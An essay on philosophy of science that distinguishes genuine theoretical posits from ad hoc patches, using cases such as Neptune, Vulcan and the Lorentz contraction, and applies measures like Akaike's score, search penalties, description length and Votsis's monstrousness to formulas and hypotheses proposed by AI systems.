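# Telling genuine theoretical posits from ad hoc patches in AI-generated science

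## What separates a genuine posit from an ad hoc patch

Scientists often add to a theory when observations disagree with it. A posit is a variable, entity or mechanism that someone adds to a theory without having directly observed it at the time, such as an unseen planet, a new particle or a hidden quantity in an equation. Some posits correspond to something real, while others are ad hoc patches, supported only by the fact that they remove the disagreement that prompted them. Philosophers of science have argued since the nineteenth century about how to tell these apart, mostly with human theorists in mind. Most of their arguments also apply to the particles, equations and mechanisms that artificial intelligence (AI) systems now propose.

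The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier twice posited an unseen planet to explain an anomaly in a known planet's orbit, and he was right once. By the mid-1840s Uranus was about two minutes of arc, roughly a fifteenth of the Moon's apparent width, from the position predicted using Newton's theory. Le Verrier and, independently, John Couch Adams in England supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and used the discrepancy to calculate where that planet should be. In September 1846 Johann Galle, observing from Berlin, found Neptune within one degree of Le Verrier's predicted position.

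Mercury's orbit also departed from prediction, but by a smaller and steadier amount. Its perihelion, the point nearest the Sun, creeps forward, and in 1859 Le Verrier found that the known planets left about 38 seconds of arc per century of this motion unexplained (the modern figure is 43). He again posited unseen mass, this time between Mercury and the Sun. Astronomers named the planet Vulcan and looked for it crossing the Sun's face and during total eclipses, but never found it. In 1915 Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the missing 43 seconds without an extra planet.

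In both cases, Le Verrier altered an auxiliary hypothesis, which is an assumption that scientists need in order to draw predictions from a theory and can change to protect the theory from a failed test. Scott (2011), in *Moving Too Fast*, illustrates this with the Moon. To predict the Moon's path from Newton's law of gravitation, scientists need its distances from the Earth and the Sun, and measuring those distances means assuming, among other things, that light travels in straight lines. When a prediction fails, any of these assumptions may be at fault. A determined theorist can therefore keep any theory consistent with any result by adjusting auxiliaries, a consequence that the physicist Pierre Duhem made famous.

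In the seventeenth century, Franciscus Linus held that nature contains no vacuum. Experiments with mercury seemed to show one in the apparently empty space at the top of a glass tube standing in a pool of the metal. To reconcile this with his view, Linus proposed that an invisible material, the funiculus, filled the space and also held the mercury up.

Both Linus and Le Verrier added something invisible to save a theory, so wanting to save a theory cannot be what makes a hypothesis an ad hoc patch. Scott makes the same point with a thought experiment. Two scientists with the same training and evidence propose the same hypothesis, one because it promises further predictions and the other because the President likes the old theory and will fund anyone who rescues it. The hypothesis deserves the same verdict in both cases. Judging hypotheses without regard to motive also suits machine proposals,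 since it is unclear what the motive of a formula-search program would be.

Le Verrier's first planet, Neptune, had an advantage over the funiculus because proposing it meant giving up an assumption that was merely convenient. Bamford (1989), in *Popper, Refutation and 'Avoidance' of Refutation*, points out that astronomers then knew very little about the region beyond Uranus, so they had little reason to believe either that it held another planet or that it didn't. It was sensible to give up the assumption that no planet lay there, and Bamford concludes that the trouble with Uranus did not refute Newton's law even provisionally. Astronomers seem to have agreed. Schindler (2018), in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, follows Jarrett Leplin in finding no evidence that anyone at the time thought the Neptune hypothesis ad hoc, although textbooks often present it as an ad hoc hypothesis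 that turned out to be correct. Scott considers Vulcan, like Neptune, a reasonable proposal, though Vulcan happened to be wrong.

### Testability

In the chapter *Falsifiability* of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), Karl Popper proposed accepting an auxiliary hypothesis only if it makes the system it joins more testable. He imagined an opponent who can rescue any system from any experiment by adding ad hoc hypotheses, changing definitions, doubting the experimenter or, as a last resort, doubting the theoretician. Popper granted that logic alone cannot stop this opponent, and he thought the only defence was to decide on rules of method such as this one.

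A theory's potential falsifiers are the statements about possible observations that it rules out, and a theory is falsifiable if it has any. For Popper, a good auxiliary hypothesis adds to these falsifiers, so that the system "prohibits more". His model case is Pauli's exclusion principle, which forbids two electrons in an atom from sharing the same quantum state and so rules out a great deal. He exempted harmless one-off assumptions from this requirement, such as attributing a single unrepeatable reading to error.

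Later writers call a posit independently testable when it has checkable consequences besides the data that prompted it. Neptune met this condition, since an empty sky at the predicted place would have counted against it. Vulcan met it too. Newton's theory without Vulcan made no prediction about small dark discs crossing the Sun, but with Vulcan on a stated orbit, it predicted that one would be visible on the dates when the planet should have passed. Vulcan was a bold, well-formed and testable posit, but it did not exist. Independent testability therefore makes a posit worth testing but doesn't show that it is true. This is consistent with Popper's view, since he offered the rule as a condition for admitting hypotheses and never as a sign of their truth.

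Popper's claim that patches lower testability is less certain than he supposed. Schindler repeats an example from the literature in which someone believes that bread nourishes, learns that bread from one region of France does not, and amends the belief to "all bread nourishes except bread grown there". The amendment is clearly a patch, yet the amended belief is about as easy to test as the original.

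Imre Lakatos, who developed Popper's approach, judged what he called research programmes rather than single hypotheses. A programme has a hard core of claims that its members keep throughout, and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they adjust to reconcile the core with the data. It progresses theoretically if each adjusted version predicts something new, and empirically if some of those predictions come true. Lakatos and Elie Zahar gave nearly the same account of three ways an adjustment can be ad hoc. It may yield no new predictions, which is Popper's complaint. It may yield new predictions that nobody has confirmed, because the tests failed or have not happened. Or it may not grow out of the programme's guiding ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) quotes Zahar's description of this last kind of change, which "does not accord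 with the spirit of the heuristic of the programme".

These tests give different results for Vulcan. It passes two of them, because unseen matter that acts by gravity is exactly the sort of thing a Newtonian programme suggests, and the posit made new predictions. It is ad hoc only in that nobody ever confirmed those predictions. But Neptune was also unconfirmed the day before Galle looked for it. A lack of confirmation shows how far testing has got, which is worth knowing about any machine's proposal, but it is little help in judging whether the proposal was reasonable.

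### The Lorentz–FitzGerald contraction

Popper's own example of an unacceptable auxiliary hypothesis came from the physics of light, and it turned out to be a poor one. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the aether, the medium in which physicists then supposed light to travel. Their instrument split a beam of light, sent the halves out and back along two arms at right angles, and compared the travel times by the interference pattern the returning beams made. Write c for the speed of light, v for the instrument's speed through the aether and L for the length of each arm. A round trip along the arm that points in the direction of motion should take

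(2L/c) ÷ (1 − v²/c²),

and a round trip along the crosswise arm should take slightly less,

(2L/c) ÷ √(1 − v²/c²).

Rotating the instrument swaps the arms, so the pattern should have shifted. Michelson and Morley saw no shift close to the expected size. Hendrik Lorentz and, independently, George FitzGerald then proposed that a body moving through the aether shrinks along its direction of motion by the factor √(1 − v²/c²). Shortening the first arm by that factor makes the two times equal, which removes the discrepancy exactly and keeps the aether in the theory.

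It looks like a patch made to measure, and Popper first wrote that it had no falsifiable consequences at all. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum showed in 1959 that it did. Let the arms have different lengths, L₁ and L₂. The contraction still removes the effect of turning the instrument, but the two travel times now differ by

2(L₁ − L₂) ÷ (c√(1 − v²/c²)),

and this quantity depends on v. The Earth's speed through the aether ought to change as the planet spins and goes round the Sun, so the pattern ought to drift over the days and months. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike ran an experiment of this kind, published in 1932, and found no such drift. The contraction hypothesis, taken by itself, was independently testable and false, much like Vulcan.

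Popper conceded the point in a footnote to *Falsifiability* ("This is a mistake") and claimed only that the contraction hypothesis was less testable than Einstein's special theory of relativity, and so could still illustrate degrees of ad hocness. Grünbaum later held that ad hoc hypotheses may well have independent consequences, but that when people call a hypothesis ad hoc, those consequences are either unsupported or already refuted.

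Physicists seem to have been bothered by a problem inside the theory rather than by any of this. Einstein called such hypotheses "highly unsatisfactory", and Lorentz admitted that inventing a special hypothesis for each new result was somewhat artificial. Yet the historian Gerald Holton, whom Schindler cites, found that nobody pressed the contraction's further predictions as decisive tests. Within the theory, Lorentz had shown that the equations for electric and magnetic fields keep their form under a certain change of coordinates. The contraction follows if the forces that hold solid matter together behave in the same way, but Lorentz wrote in 1895 that there was no reason to assume they do. Janssen (2002), in *Reconsidering a Scientific Revolution*, identifies this extra assumption about matter as what Lorentz needed to account for the failed attempts to detect the Earth's motion. Lorentz's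 theory left it a coincidence that matter and fields obey laws with the same symmetry, whereas Einstein's explains the shared symmetry by the fact that both exist in the same space and time.

Lorentz seems to have seen the charge this way too. In a 1915 letter to Einstein, he wrote that the contraction would have looked less ad hoc if he had stressed the argument from molecular forces more. He also admitted that he had thought of that argument only after he had the contraction.

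### Coherence with the rest of the theory

Schindler bases a definition on this episode. A hypothesis H, introduced to save a theory T from evidence E, is ad hoc if and only if E is evidence for H, but neither T nor the accepted background theories give good reason to believe H rather than its denial. The reasons must be theoretical. They may be a derivation or a causal explanation, or T may rule out the alternatives. T or the background theories must also have empirical support of their own, since otherwise one could justify any patch by inventing a theory to support it.

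Ancient astronomy gives the clearest example. Observers never see Mercury more than about 28 degrees from the Sun, or Venus more than about 47. Ptolemaic astronomers had each planet move on a small circle, an epicycle, whose centre went round the Earth. To get the limits right, they assumed that the centres of Mercury's and Venus's epicycles always stay on the line from the Earth to the Sun. Nothing else in the system required this. In Copernicus's system, both planets orbit inside the Earth's orbit, so they cannot appear far from the Sun. As Schindler notes, the Ptolemaic assumption also predicted every later sighting correctly, so an assumption can make many successful predictions and still be ad hoc.

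On this definition Neptune was never ad hoc, because Newton's theory gave good reason to expect a planet once Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit. Schindler does not discuss Vulcan, but by the same reasoning it was not ad hoc either. The reason for believing in Vulcan came from Newton's theory, which had excellent support everywhere else but was wrong about Mercury. A coherence test measures how well present knowledge supports a posit, so it will favour a wrong posit that fits current theory over a correct one that does not.

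An ad hoc posit has weak theoretical backing, but it can still be true. Copernicus had to suppose that the stars were far more distant than anyone thought, because observers could not detect the shift in their positions that a moving Earth should cause. Schindler counts this supposition as ad hoc because it conflicted with accepted views at the time, yet it was correct. Max Planck introduced the quantum of energy to fit the spectrum of radiation from hot bodies, with no theory to justify it, and physicists spent decades building one that did. The Higgs mechanism, which gives particles their masses in the standard model of particle physics, struck many physicists as ad hoc because experimenters must put the masses in by hand and because nothing explains the fine-tuning of the Higgs particle's own mass. Friederich and colleagues argued in 2014 that finding the particle had ended its ad hoc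 status. Schindler replies that the discovery answered none of the complaints. This seems right, since the discovery showed that the particle exists but left the masses to be put in by hand and the fine-tuning unexplained.

Competent people also apply the same standard to the same case and disagree. Scott denies that Planck's constant was ad hoc, arguing that Planck had no choice of value because his law had to agree with an earlier one that was accurate over part of the spectrum. Holton thought such judgements were partly a matter of scientific taste. The philosopher J. Christopher Hunt goes further, holding that there are ultimately only hypotheses, with no real distinction between ad hoc ones and others. Schindler replies that the connections between a hypothesis and a theory can be real even if scientists are sometimes mistaken about whether the two cohere and reasonably differ about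 which connections matter most. This is persuasive, but it leaves open how anyone would settle a close case, and a programmer cannot simply code a definition that relies on "good reason". In *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters Within*, Votsis proposes a measure of ad hocness, partly with scientific machines in mind, but concedes that it is impracticable in its current form. Formal scores for complexity and for the extent of a search are an alternative approach.

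### Prediction and accommodation

Neptune's discovery impressed people because the calculation came before the sighting. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether that order matters. Accommodation means fitting a hypothesis to results already in hand. A novel prediction is one whose result either was unknown when someone formed the hypothesis or played no part in forming it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Whewell thought that luck could never explain a theory's success in predicting something surprising, so any theory with such a success had to be true. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, lists Leibniz, Huygens, Peirce, Duhem and Kuhn among those who also gave prediction extra weight.

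John Stuart Mill denied that a hypothesis earns extra support by predicting data rather than fitting data already known. He wrote that fulfilled predictions were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar", and he found it strange that scientific thinkers should set much store by them. In 1921, John Maynard Keynes explained why predictions seem to carry extra weight. Someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some earlier ground for it. That ground and the later fit together give good support, but people credit the timing. If the hypothesis was only a guess, the fact that it came first adds no support.

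The discovery of Neptune fits Keynes's view rather well. Newton's theory was the earlier ground for the prediction, and without it, correctly predicting the planet's position would have been a curiosity. The discovery also shows where Whewell overreached. Newton's theory produced one of the most striking predictions in the history of science and still misses Mercury's motion by 43 arcseconds a century, so a surprising success does not guarantee that the theory behind it is true, even when the posit itself is real.

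Much of the later debate concerned what "novel" should mean. Lakatos first required a fact to be "hitherto unexpected". Carrier's *On Novel Facts* (1988) observes that this is very strict, because the fact must be improbable given existing knowledge as well as unknown. Lakatos soon relaxed the requirement to include old facts that a programme explains in a new way. Barnes, in *The Paradox of Predictivism*, sets out the main proposals. A result is temporally novel if nobody knew it when the theorist proposed the theory. On Alan Musgrave's account, a result is novel if no rival theory explains it. On the account from Zahar and John Worrall, a result is use-novel if it played no part in constructing the theory, even if it had been common knowledge for decades.

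Zahar's example was the anomalous advance of Mercury's perihelion. Astronomers had known about it for more than fifty years when Einstein derived it, so it had no temporal novelty. But on Zahar's account, Einstein had not used it to construct general relativity, whereas Le Verrier had used it to posit the planet Vulcan. The same data therefore supported Einstein's theory much more strongly than it supported Le Verrier's planet.

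Critics were uncomfortable with this because it seems to make the strength of evidence depend on a theorist's private thoughts. Leplin objected that a theorist's hopes and intentions have no bearing on how good the theory is. In his mature view, Worrall answers the objection by looking at free parameters, the quantities that a theory's core leaves open. For example, the wave theory of light leaves open the wavelength of sodium light. A physicist can calculate it by measuring the bright and dark fringes that the light makes after passing through two slits. The fringes then support the version of the wave theory with that wavelength, but only if there is already independent reason to accept the wave theory. Worrall calls this conditional confirmation. If the same version, with its wavelength now fixed, correctly predicts the pattern from a single slit, that result supports the wave theory itself.

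Le Verrier set the mass and orbit of Vulcan, a hypothetical planet, to fit Mercury's motion, so their agreement with that motion was not evidence that the planet existed. Neptune's mass and orbit were set from Uranus's motion in the same way. But astronomers then saw Neptune through a telescope, and this supported its existence because the observation had played no part in setting those parameters.

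Data can support a hypothesis that someone built from them. In Colin Howson's example, someone draws a large number of tickets at random from an urn of black and white ones, finds that some fraction are black, and proposes that about the same fraction of the whole urn is black. The hypothesis was built entirely from the data, and the data support it very well. Deborah Mayo makes the same point with a class's average test score, which a teacher computes entirely from the scores and which could hardly be wrong. In each case a trustworthy background model, random draws or plain arithmetic, connects the data to the conclusion. Accommodation is risky when the background model is in doubt, as it usually is when someone posits a new entity.

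Maher's thought experiment shows what successful prediction adds. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and says that the next will be heads. Another announces all hundred outcomes in advance and gets the first 99 right. Almost everyone trusts the second person more about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses by luck is one in 2⁹⁹, so the success is strong evidence that this person has a reliable method, which is the reason to trust the last prediction. Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads. The two people then seem about equally worth believing, because anyone can see the pattern in the sequence.

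Lange's variation favours Keynes in principle, because the date on which someone proposed a hypothesis doesn't itself affect how well the evidence supports it. It favours Whewell in practice, because the date can indicate things that are often hard to see directly, such as whether the theorist adjusted the hypothesis to fit the data, or how good the method behind it is. Some of this is easier to check with machines. A laboratory can log which data a program received and run the program on hundreds of problems to learn how often its proposals hold up, neither of which was possible with Le Verrier.

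### Three kinds of system that produce posits

How much a log reveals depends on the kind of system that produced it. The oldest kind searches for formulas. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces this approach to BACON, a family of programs that Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues described in 1987. BACON rediscovered the forms of known laws by looking for constant ratios, products and differences among measured quantities. Researchers now call the task symbolic regression, meaning a computer search for a short formula that fits data. A posit from such a program is an extra term or constant in an equation. Anyone can read it, but the output typically includes no reason for it beyond the fit.

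The posits in neural networks are harder to read. A network can learn to compress many measurements into a few internal numbers and predict further measurements from those numbers alone. Each number is a latent variable, a quantity in a model that no instrument in the study records directly. It is unlabeled, and it might track something physical, such as mass or charge, or be a mixture of quantities that happens to help with prediction. Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, expect that large models that extract such representations from astronomical data may become useful tools even if their workings stay opaque. They are less enthusiastic about programs that rediscover Newton's laws, and think such programs have had little effect on astronomy.

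The newest kind is the agent, a language model that acts in steps, using tools such as code, simulators or experiments. King describes agents that break a goal into smaller tasks, search the literature, write and run software, inspect the results and change their plans. An agent can propose a posit complete with an equation, a mechanism and a paragraph on why the mechanism is plausible. Theoretical reasons matter on the coherence account, so that paragraph is welcome, but it deserves some suspicion. Lorentz found his explanation in molecular forces after he already had the contraction hypothesis, and a language model can write a rationale for nearly anything in seconds.

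All these systems can overfit, which means matching the noise in the data at hand and so predicting new data less well. If ten noisy points come from a straight-line relationship, a polynomial with ten adjustable coefficients can pass through every point, but it may swing far from the line between and beyond them. The straight line misses most of the points slightly but predicts an eleventh much better. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober have used overfitting to explain why accommodation deserves suspicion, since a theorist can fit data too closely only after seeing them.

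The standard precaution is to test the hypothesis on held-out data, which researchers keep from the system while it builds the hypothesis and reserve for testing. This makes use-novelty a routine check. If a formula with many adjustable constants does well on observations that were not used to set them, it probably does more than fit noise. The precaution weakens if researchers try a thousand formulas on the same held-out data and report the best, because they have then used those data to choose the hypothesis.

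Held-out data guard well against overfitting but much less well against patches. Suppose an astronomer in 1860 had set aside every third observation of Mercury and added to Newton's theory only the claim that Mercury's perihelion advances about 40 arcseconds per century faster than the theory predicts. The claim would have predicted the held-out observations very well, but it would still be a patch, because it explains nothing and has no consequences for any other body. The held-out observations were also the same kind as those that suggested the claim. A harder test needs a different kind of data, as when astronomers posited a planet to explain irregularities in Uranus's motion and then found Neptune with a telescope.

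With agents, it is also hard to know what counts as held out. A language model's training text may include the papers that reported the result it is supposed to predict, and keeping the data file away from the agent does not remove what the model has already learned. The test means little unless the result was unpublished when the model's training ended or has not yet been measured.

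## Measures of ad hocness that a machine could compute

The risk of overfitting gives a reason to value successful predictions whatever the theorist's motives. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that fitting a theory to known data is faulty only when nothing in the method guards against overfitting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their example of two scientists who end up with the same data. Penny Predictor builds her theory from the first part of the data and then accurately predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator waits for all the data and builds a theory to fit them. Annie may have overfitted the data, but Penny probably hasn't, because matching the noise in the first part would have made her predictions of the second part less accurate.

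On this account, the order of work matters only when Penny and Annie propose different theories and an onlooker can't examine both and calculate how well each one balances fit against simplicity. In that case, Penny's success is informative. An onlooker can often do this calculation for a formula that a program has produced.

### Akaike's score

The score that Hitchcock and Sober use comes from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, who published it in 1973. Take a model with k adjustable numbers, such as a straight line, which has two. Adjust the numbers until the model gives the observed data the highest probability it can. The natural logarithm of that probability is the log-likelihood, and Akaike's score is

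ln P(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k.

Higher scores are better. The log-likelihood alone overstates how well the fitted model will predict new data from the same source, because the researcher uses the same data to choose the numbers and to judge the result. Akaike showed that, with enough data, this excess averages about one unit for each fitted number, so subtracting k removes the bias. A polynomial with ten coefficients has eight more than a straight line, so to score higher it must raise the log-likelihood by more than 8, which means making the data about 3,000 times more probable.

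Because Akaike's score concerns only data "from the same source", it can rank a patch above a testable posit. Two repairs to Newton's account of Mercury show this. One is the bare claim that the planet's perihelion advances by an extra 38 arcseconds per century, which adds one fitted number. The other is a hypothetical planet, Vulcan, which adds a mass and up to six numbers for its orbit. Both remove the misfit, so the bare claim gets the better Akaike score on the Mercury data alone. Vulcan's extra numbers bring no advantage until someone looks for the planet.

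The count k can also miss fitting that has already happened, a problem that Malcolm Forster and Sober raised in 1994. Suppose someone fits a cubic curve, which has four coefficients, to some data, then treats the best-fitting curve, with its numbers filled in, as a model in its own right. This model has no adjustable numbers, so Akaike's score applies no penalty to it, and it beats every other polynomial model up to the cubics. Fatollahi and Alishahi (2022), in *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection*, simulated this manoeuvre ten million times with 100 data points per run. The score overstated the curve's predictive accuracy by 3.9991 units on average, almost exactly the four-unit penalty that the relabelling had avoided.

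Their remedy is to admit a model only if there is some reason to consider it besides the current data. If a theory had already supplied those four coefficients, the single curve would be a legitimate candidate and its close fit would be strong evidence for it. Applying this remedy requires a record of where each number came from. A formula printed with the constant 2.37 has no adjustable numbers left, but the program may have tried thousands of values before settling on that one.

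### Charging for the search

Fatollahi and Alishahi also warn against adding candidate models freely and hoping the score will eliminate the bad ones. The more models a researcher compares, the more likely it is that a poor one scores well by luck. The philosopher Deborah Mayo gives an example, repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, of a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. The study found several high correlations, but with so many comparisons, some were likely to arise by chance.

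Suppose a program has a sound model of some data and tries to improve it by adding one of 1,000 terms, each unrelated to the data and with one adjustable coefficient. Each term will still raise the log-likelihood a little, because an adjustable coefficient can always match some of the noise. With enough data, the increase is distributed like half the square of a draw from a standard normal distribution. About 16 per cent of useless terms then raise the log-likelihood by more than 1, and about one in a thousand raises it by more than 5.4. If the 1,000 terms are independent, the best will typically raise it by about 5.4 or slightly more.

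Akaike's score applies a penalty of 1 for the new coefficient, so the useless term still improves the score by more than four units, and the program accepts it. Someone who saw only the final formula would conclude that the term made the data over 200 times more probable. The Bayesian information criterion, a common alternative, applies a penalty of half the logarithm of the number of observations. It would reject the term only with more than about 50,000 observations, and its penalty doesn't depend on how many terms the program tries.

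A search penalty addresses this problem directly by deducting for the number of alternatives tried. The natural penalty for picking one term out of 1,000 is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. The useless term gained only 5.4, less than the penalty, so the program rejects it. *Identifying important predictors in large data bases* (2020) traces a penalty of this size to the risk inflation criterion of Foster and George. It also links the penalty to the Bonferroni rule, under which a researcher who runs 1,000 tests divides the acceptable error rate by 1,000.

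Even with this penalty, mistakes remain fairly common. In the example, at least one useless term gains more than 6.9 in about 18 per cent of searches. The PASTIS criterion, from *Model selection for stochastic dynamics* (Gerardos, 2025), lets the researcher choose how much of this risk to accept. It penalizes each term in the model by ln(n₀/p), where n₀ is the number of candidate terms and p is the tolerated probability of including more terms than necessary. With 1,000 candidates and p = 0.05, the penalty is about 9.9, and a useless term gets through in fewer than one search in a hundred. However, the program will also discard a real term that gains only 8 units.

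Gerardos tested PASTIS on simulated systems with known equations, including a predator-prey model and a model of reacting chemicals that spread through space. PASTIS recovered the exact equations more reliably than Akaike's score, the Bayesian information criterion or cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest. The comparison with cross-validation is the most useful for judging AI-generated formulas, because an explicit penalty for the search did better than the usual precaution of testing on held-out data.

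The figures for the 1,000 terms assume, among other things, that the terms are independent and that the size of the noise is known. Real candidate terms overlap, as x² and x³ do over a short range, so 1,000 of them behave like a smaller number of independent ones and the full penalty is too harsh. A mistake about the noise matters more. If the errors are twice as large as assumed, every chance gain is four times as large, and the best useless term gains about 22 units instead of 5.4, which is more than any of the penalties above.

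Above all, the calculation needs the true number of attempts. If the program tries 1,000 terms and its user reports ten, a reader will apply a penalty of ln 10, or about 2.3, and accept the useless term. If the program also tries every pair of terms, the penalty for choosing one of the 499,500 pairs rises to about 13.1. A laboratory can log every formula that its own software fits, but not the alternatives that other scientists tried on the same data and abandoned before publishing the papers in a language model's training text. This is a particular worry where many people have analysed the same few data sets, as with the dark-energy equations discussed later.

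### Minimum description length

The charge of ln 1,000 also follows from a more general idea, the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen developed from the late 1970s. Imagine sending the data to someone as a string of binary digits, or bits. A hypothesis can shorten the message, because the sender can state the hypothesis and then describe only how the data depart from it. The best hypothesis is the one that makes the total shortest:

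length of the hypothesis + length of the data, given the hypothesis.

Picking one item from a list of 1,000 takes about 10 bits (ln 1,000 nats). The best-fitting useless term raises the log-likelihood by 5.4, which shortens the description of the data by about 7.8 bits. Naming the term therefore takes more bits than the term saves, even before counting the bits needed for its coefficient.

This gives the complaint that a theory is ad hoc one fairly precise meaning. A hypothesis that lists its exceptions one by one is about as long as the observations it is supposed to summarise. But length depends on the language the message is written in. A program with a built-in symbol for an epicycle can add one to a planetary theory using fewer symbols than a program that has to spell it out. Whoever chooses the program's symbols therefore decides in advance which posits will look simple.

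APS's *The Minimum Description Length Principle* (2016), an introduction for psychologists, describes a model's complexity as its "wiggle room". One can measure this by testing how closely the model fits random data sets, since a more flexible model will fit more of them well. Counting parameters can miss this, because models with the same number of parameters may differ greatly in flexibility. Dowe, Gardner and Oppy, in *Bayes not Bust! Why Simplicity is no Problem for Bayesians*, defend a related measure, minimum message length, and argue that it does well on many statistical problems where Akaike's score is inadequate.

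### Votsis's monstrousness measure

These scores depend on counts of parameters, symbols or attempts. Votsis instead asks whether the parts of a hypothesis are related to one another. He begins with a loophole in Popper's demand for independent testability. Someone could hypothesise that Zeus exists, is sometimes angry and lights up the sky with thunderbolts whenever he is, then add the true statement that objects near the Earth's surface fall with an acceleration of about 9.81 metres per second squared. The combined hypothesis has correct testable consequences besides lightning, but Zeus is as ad hoc as before. A program rewarded for each testable consequence could repeat this trick without limit.

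Votsis blames the lack of any connection between the two statements. He calls two parts of a hypothesis disjointed if no consequence of one is related to any consequence of the other in any of these ways:

- they share some content that is at least partly true;
- the truth of one changes the probability of the other;
- together they imply some simple fact that neither implies alone.

The definition excludes trivial consequences, such as "A or B", which any two claims share. The probabilities are objective frequencies or tendencies in the world, so the verdict doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Support cannot pass between disjointed parts. For example, lightning confirms that the sky sometimes lights up, which is part of what the Zeus hypothesis implies, but it doesn't support the existence of Zeus.

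Votsis expects nearly every hypothesis to have some disjointed parts, so he measures disjointedness by degree. His measure, "monstrousness" (after Frankenstein's monster), is the number of disjointed pairs of parts divided by the total number of pairs. He counts the pairs across every way of dividing the hypothesis in two, so that rewording it can't change the result. In a simplified example, a hypothesis makes three claims, two saying that particular birds are white swans and one saying that a particular star is a white dwarf. There are three ways to separate one claim from the other two, and each gives two pairs with a claim from either side, for six in total. Four of these pair a swan claim with the star claim and are disjointed, so the monstrousness is 4/6, or about 0.67. If the third claim were also about a swan, the monstrousness would be 0.

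On a simple reading, minimum description length gives a long list of white swans a worse score than the general statement "all the observed swans are white" because the statement is shorter. Votsis's measure gives both the same score, provided they have the same content. He considers it an advantage that his measure depends on facts about the world, while description length favours the shorter hypothesis whatever the facts. This dependence is also the measure's main practical weakness, because the objective probabilities are mostly unknown.

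Lorentz's contraction hypothesis shows how serious that weakness is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Marc Lange regards the hypothesis and Lorentz's theory of electricity and magnetism as an arbitrary conjunction, because evidence for either gave no support to the other. But the two are closely connected if Lorentz's extra assumption about the forces in matter is right. Nobody knew in 1895 whether it was, so the monstrousness of his theory couldn't have been calculated when it would have been most useful.

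Votsis also admits that the measure doesn't distinguish weak connections from strong ones. It may be too lenient towards patches as well. Newton's theory and the bare claim about Mercury's extra 38 arcseconds together imply the planet's total advance, which neither implies alone, so they seem to count as connected on that point. The Vulcan hypothesis would probably score very well, even though Vulcan doesn't exist, because it connects with Newton's theory in the same ways as the Neptune hypothesis.

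As a practical substitute, Votsis suggests checking only the logical relations between parts, such as whether two of them jointly imply something new. Software can do this for claims in a suitable form.

### Finding an axiom that explains a formula

*AI Noether* (Srivastava, Dash and colleagues, 2025) describes software that uses logical relations of this sort for a different purpose. Symbolic regression often produces a formula that fits the data but doesn't follow from any accepted theory. Given such a formula and the axioms of an existing theory, AI-Noether searches for a missing axiom that would make the formula derivable. The axioms and the formula must all be polynomial equations.

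Their worked example has five quantities. The known axiom is x² = ay², and the data show that b²x² = az². Nobody has measured y, so the data cannot directly reveal how y relates to the other quantities. Multiplying the axiom by b² gives b²x² = ab²y², and subtracting the formula leaves

a(z² − b²y²) = 0.

This holds if a = 0, if z = by or if z = −by. Adding any one of these equations to the known axiom makes the formula derivable. In general, the software takes the set of all solutions that satisfy both the axioms and the formula and splits it into pieces that cannot be split further. It then tests whether adding any one of the equations that define each piece makes the formula derivable. If no single axiom is enough, it reports that. Srivastava and colleagues show that the software can recover missing axioms behind Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the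 time it takes to orbit.

A new axiom from this procedure gets little support from the formula it explains. The software keeps only axioms that yield the formula, so deriving the formula from one of them does not test that axiom. In the worked example, all three candidates pass equally well, even though z = by and z = −by contradict each other unless both sides are zero. Srivastava and colleagues point out that context can rule some candidates out. For instance, a = 0 is not an interesting condition if a is the mass of a pendulum. The procedure also cannot detect that a formula is wrong. If symbolic regression has fitted noise, the software will still search for an axiom that explains the noise.

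But when the axiom has consequences elsewhere, measuring y would show which candidate is right. Isaac Newton's reasoning about gravity is an example. For circular orbits, Kepler's third law implies that the planets' acceleration towards the Sun falls off as the square of their distance from it. If the Earth's attraction follows the same rule, the Moon, which is about 60 Earth radii away, should accelerate towards the Earth at 1/3,600 of the acceleration of objects falling at the surface. That is about 0.0027 metres per second squared, which matches the Moon's motion. An inverse-square axiom added only to recover Kepler's law would have been a reasonable guess, and the Moon's motion gave it independent support.

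### A theory with an adjustable language model

In the study of reading, researchers can now repair a theory by retraining a neural network. Surprisal theory holds that a word is harder to read the less expected it is. A word's surprisal is minus the logarithm of the probability that a language model gives it after the preceding words. The theory claims that

difficulty = a × surprisal + baseline,

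where a is a positive constant and the baseline may vary with the preceding words. Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, proves that, for practically any pattern of difficulty, some language model makes this equation true.

The proof constructs the language model from the difficulties. It gives each possible next word a weight of e raised to the power of minus its difficulty, then divides by the total weight to get probabilities. If three words could come next, with difficulties 1, 2 and 3, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and their surprisals are about 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41. Each word's difficulty is its surprisal plus about 0.59. If readers had found the first word hardest and the third easiest, the same method would have produced a different model that fitted equally well. The only other requirement is a mild condition that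 prevents the model from giving probability to sentences that never end.

For about two decades the theory avoided this problem because researchers trained their language models on ordinary text. Cotterell argues that they were assuming, without stating it, that the right model is the one that best captures the text people write. This assumption made the theory testable, since it implied that better models of text should predict reading times better, and early results supported this. In 2023, however, Oh and Schuler found that predictions of reading times improve with larger models only up to a point and then get worse. Later work extended the finding to several families of models and to brain scans. Some researchers reply that the middle layers of large models still predict reading times well. Cotterell answers that this doesn't save the original claim, which was about how closely a model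 matches text.

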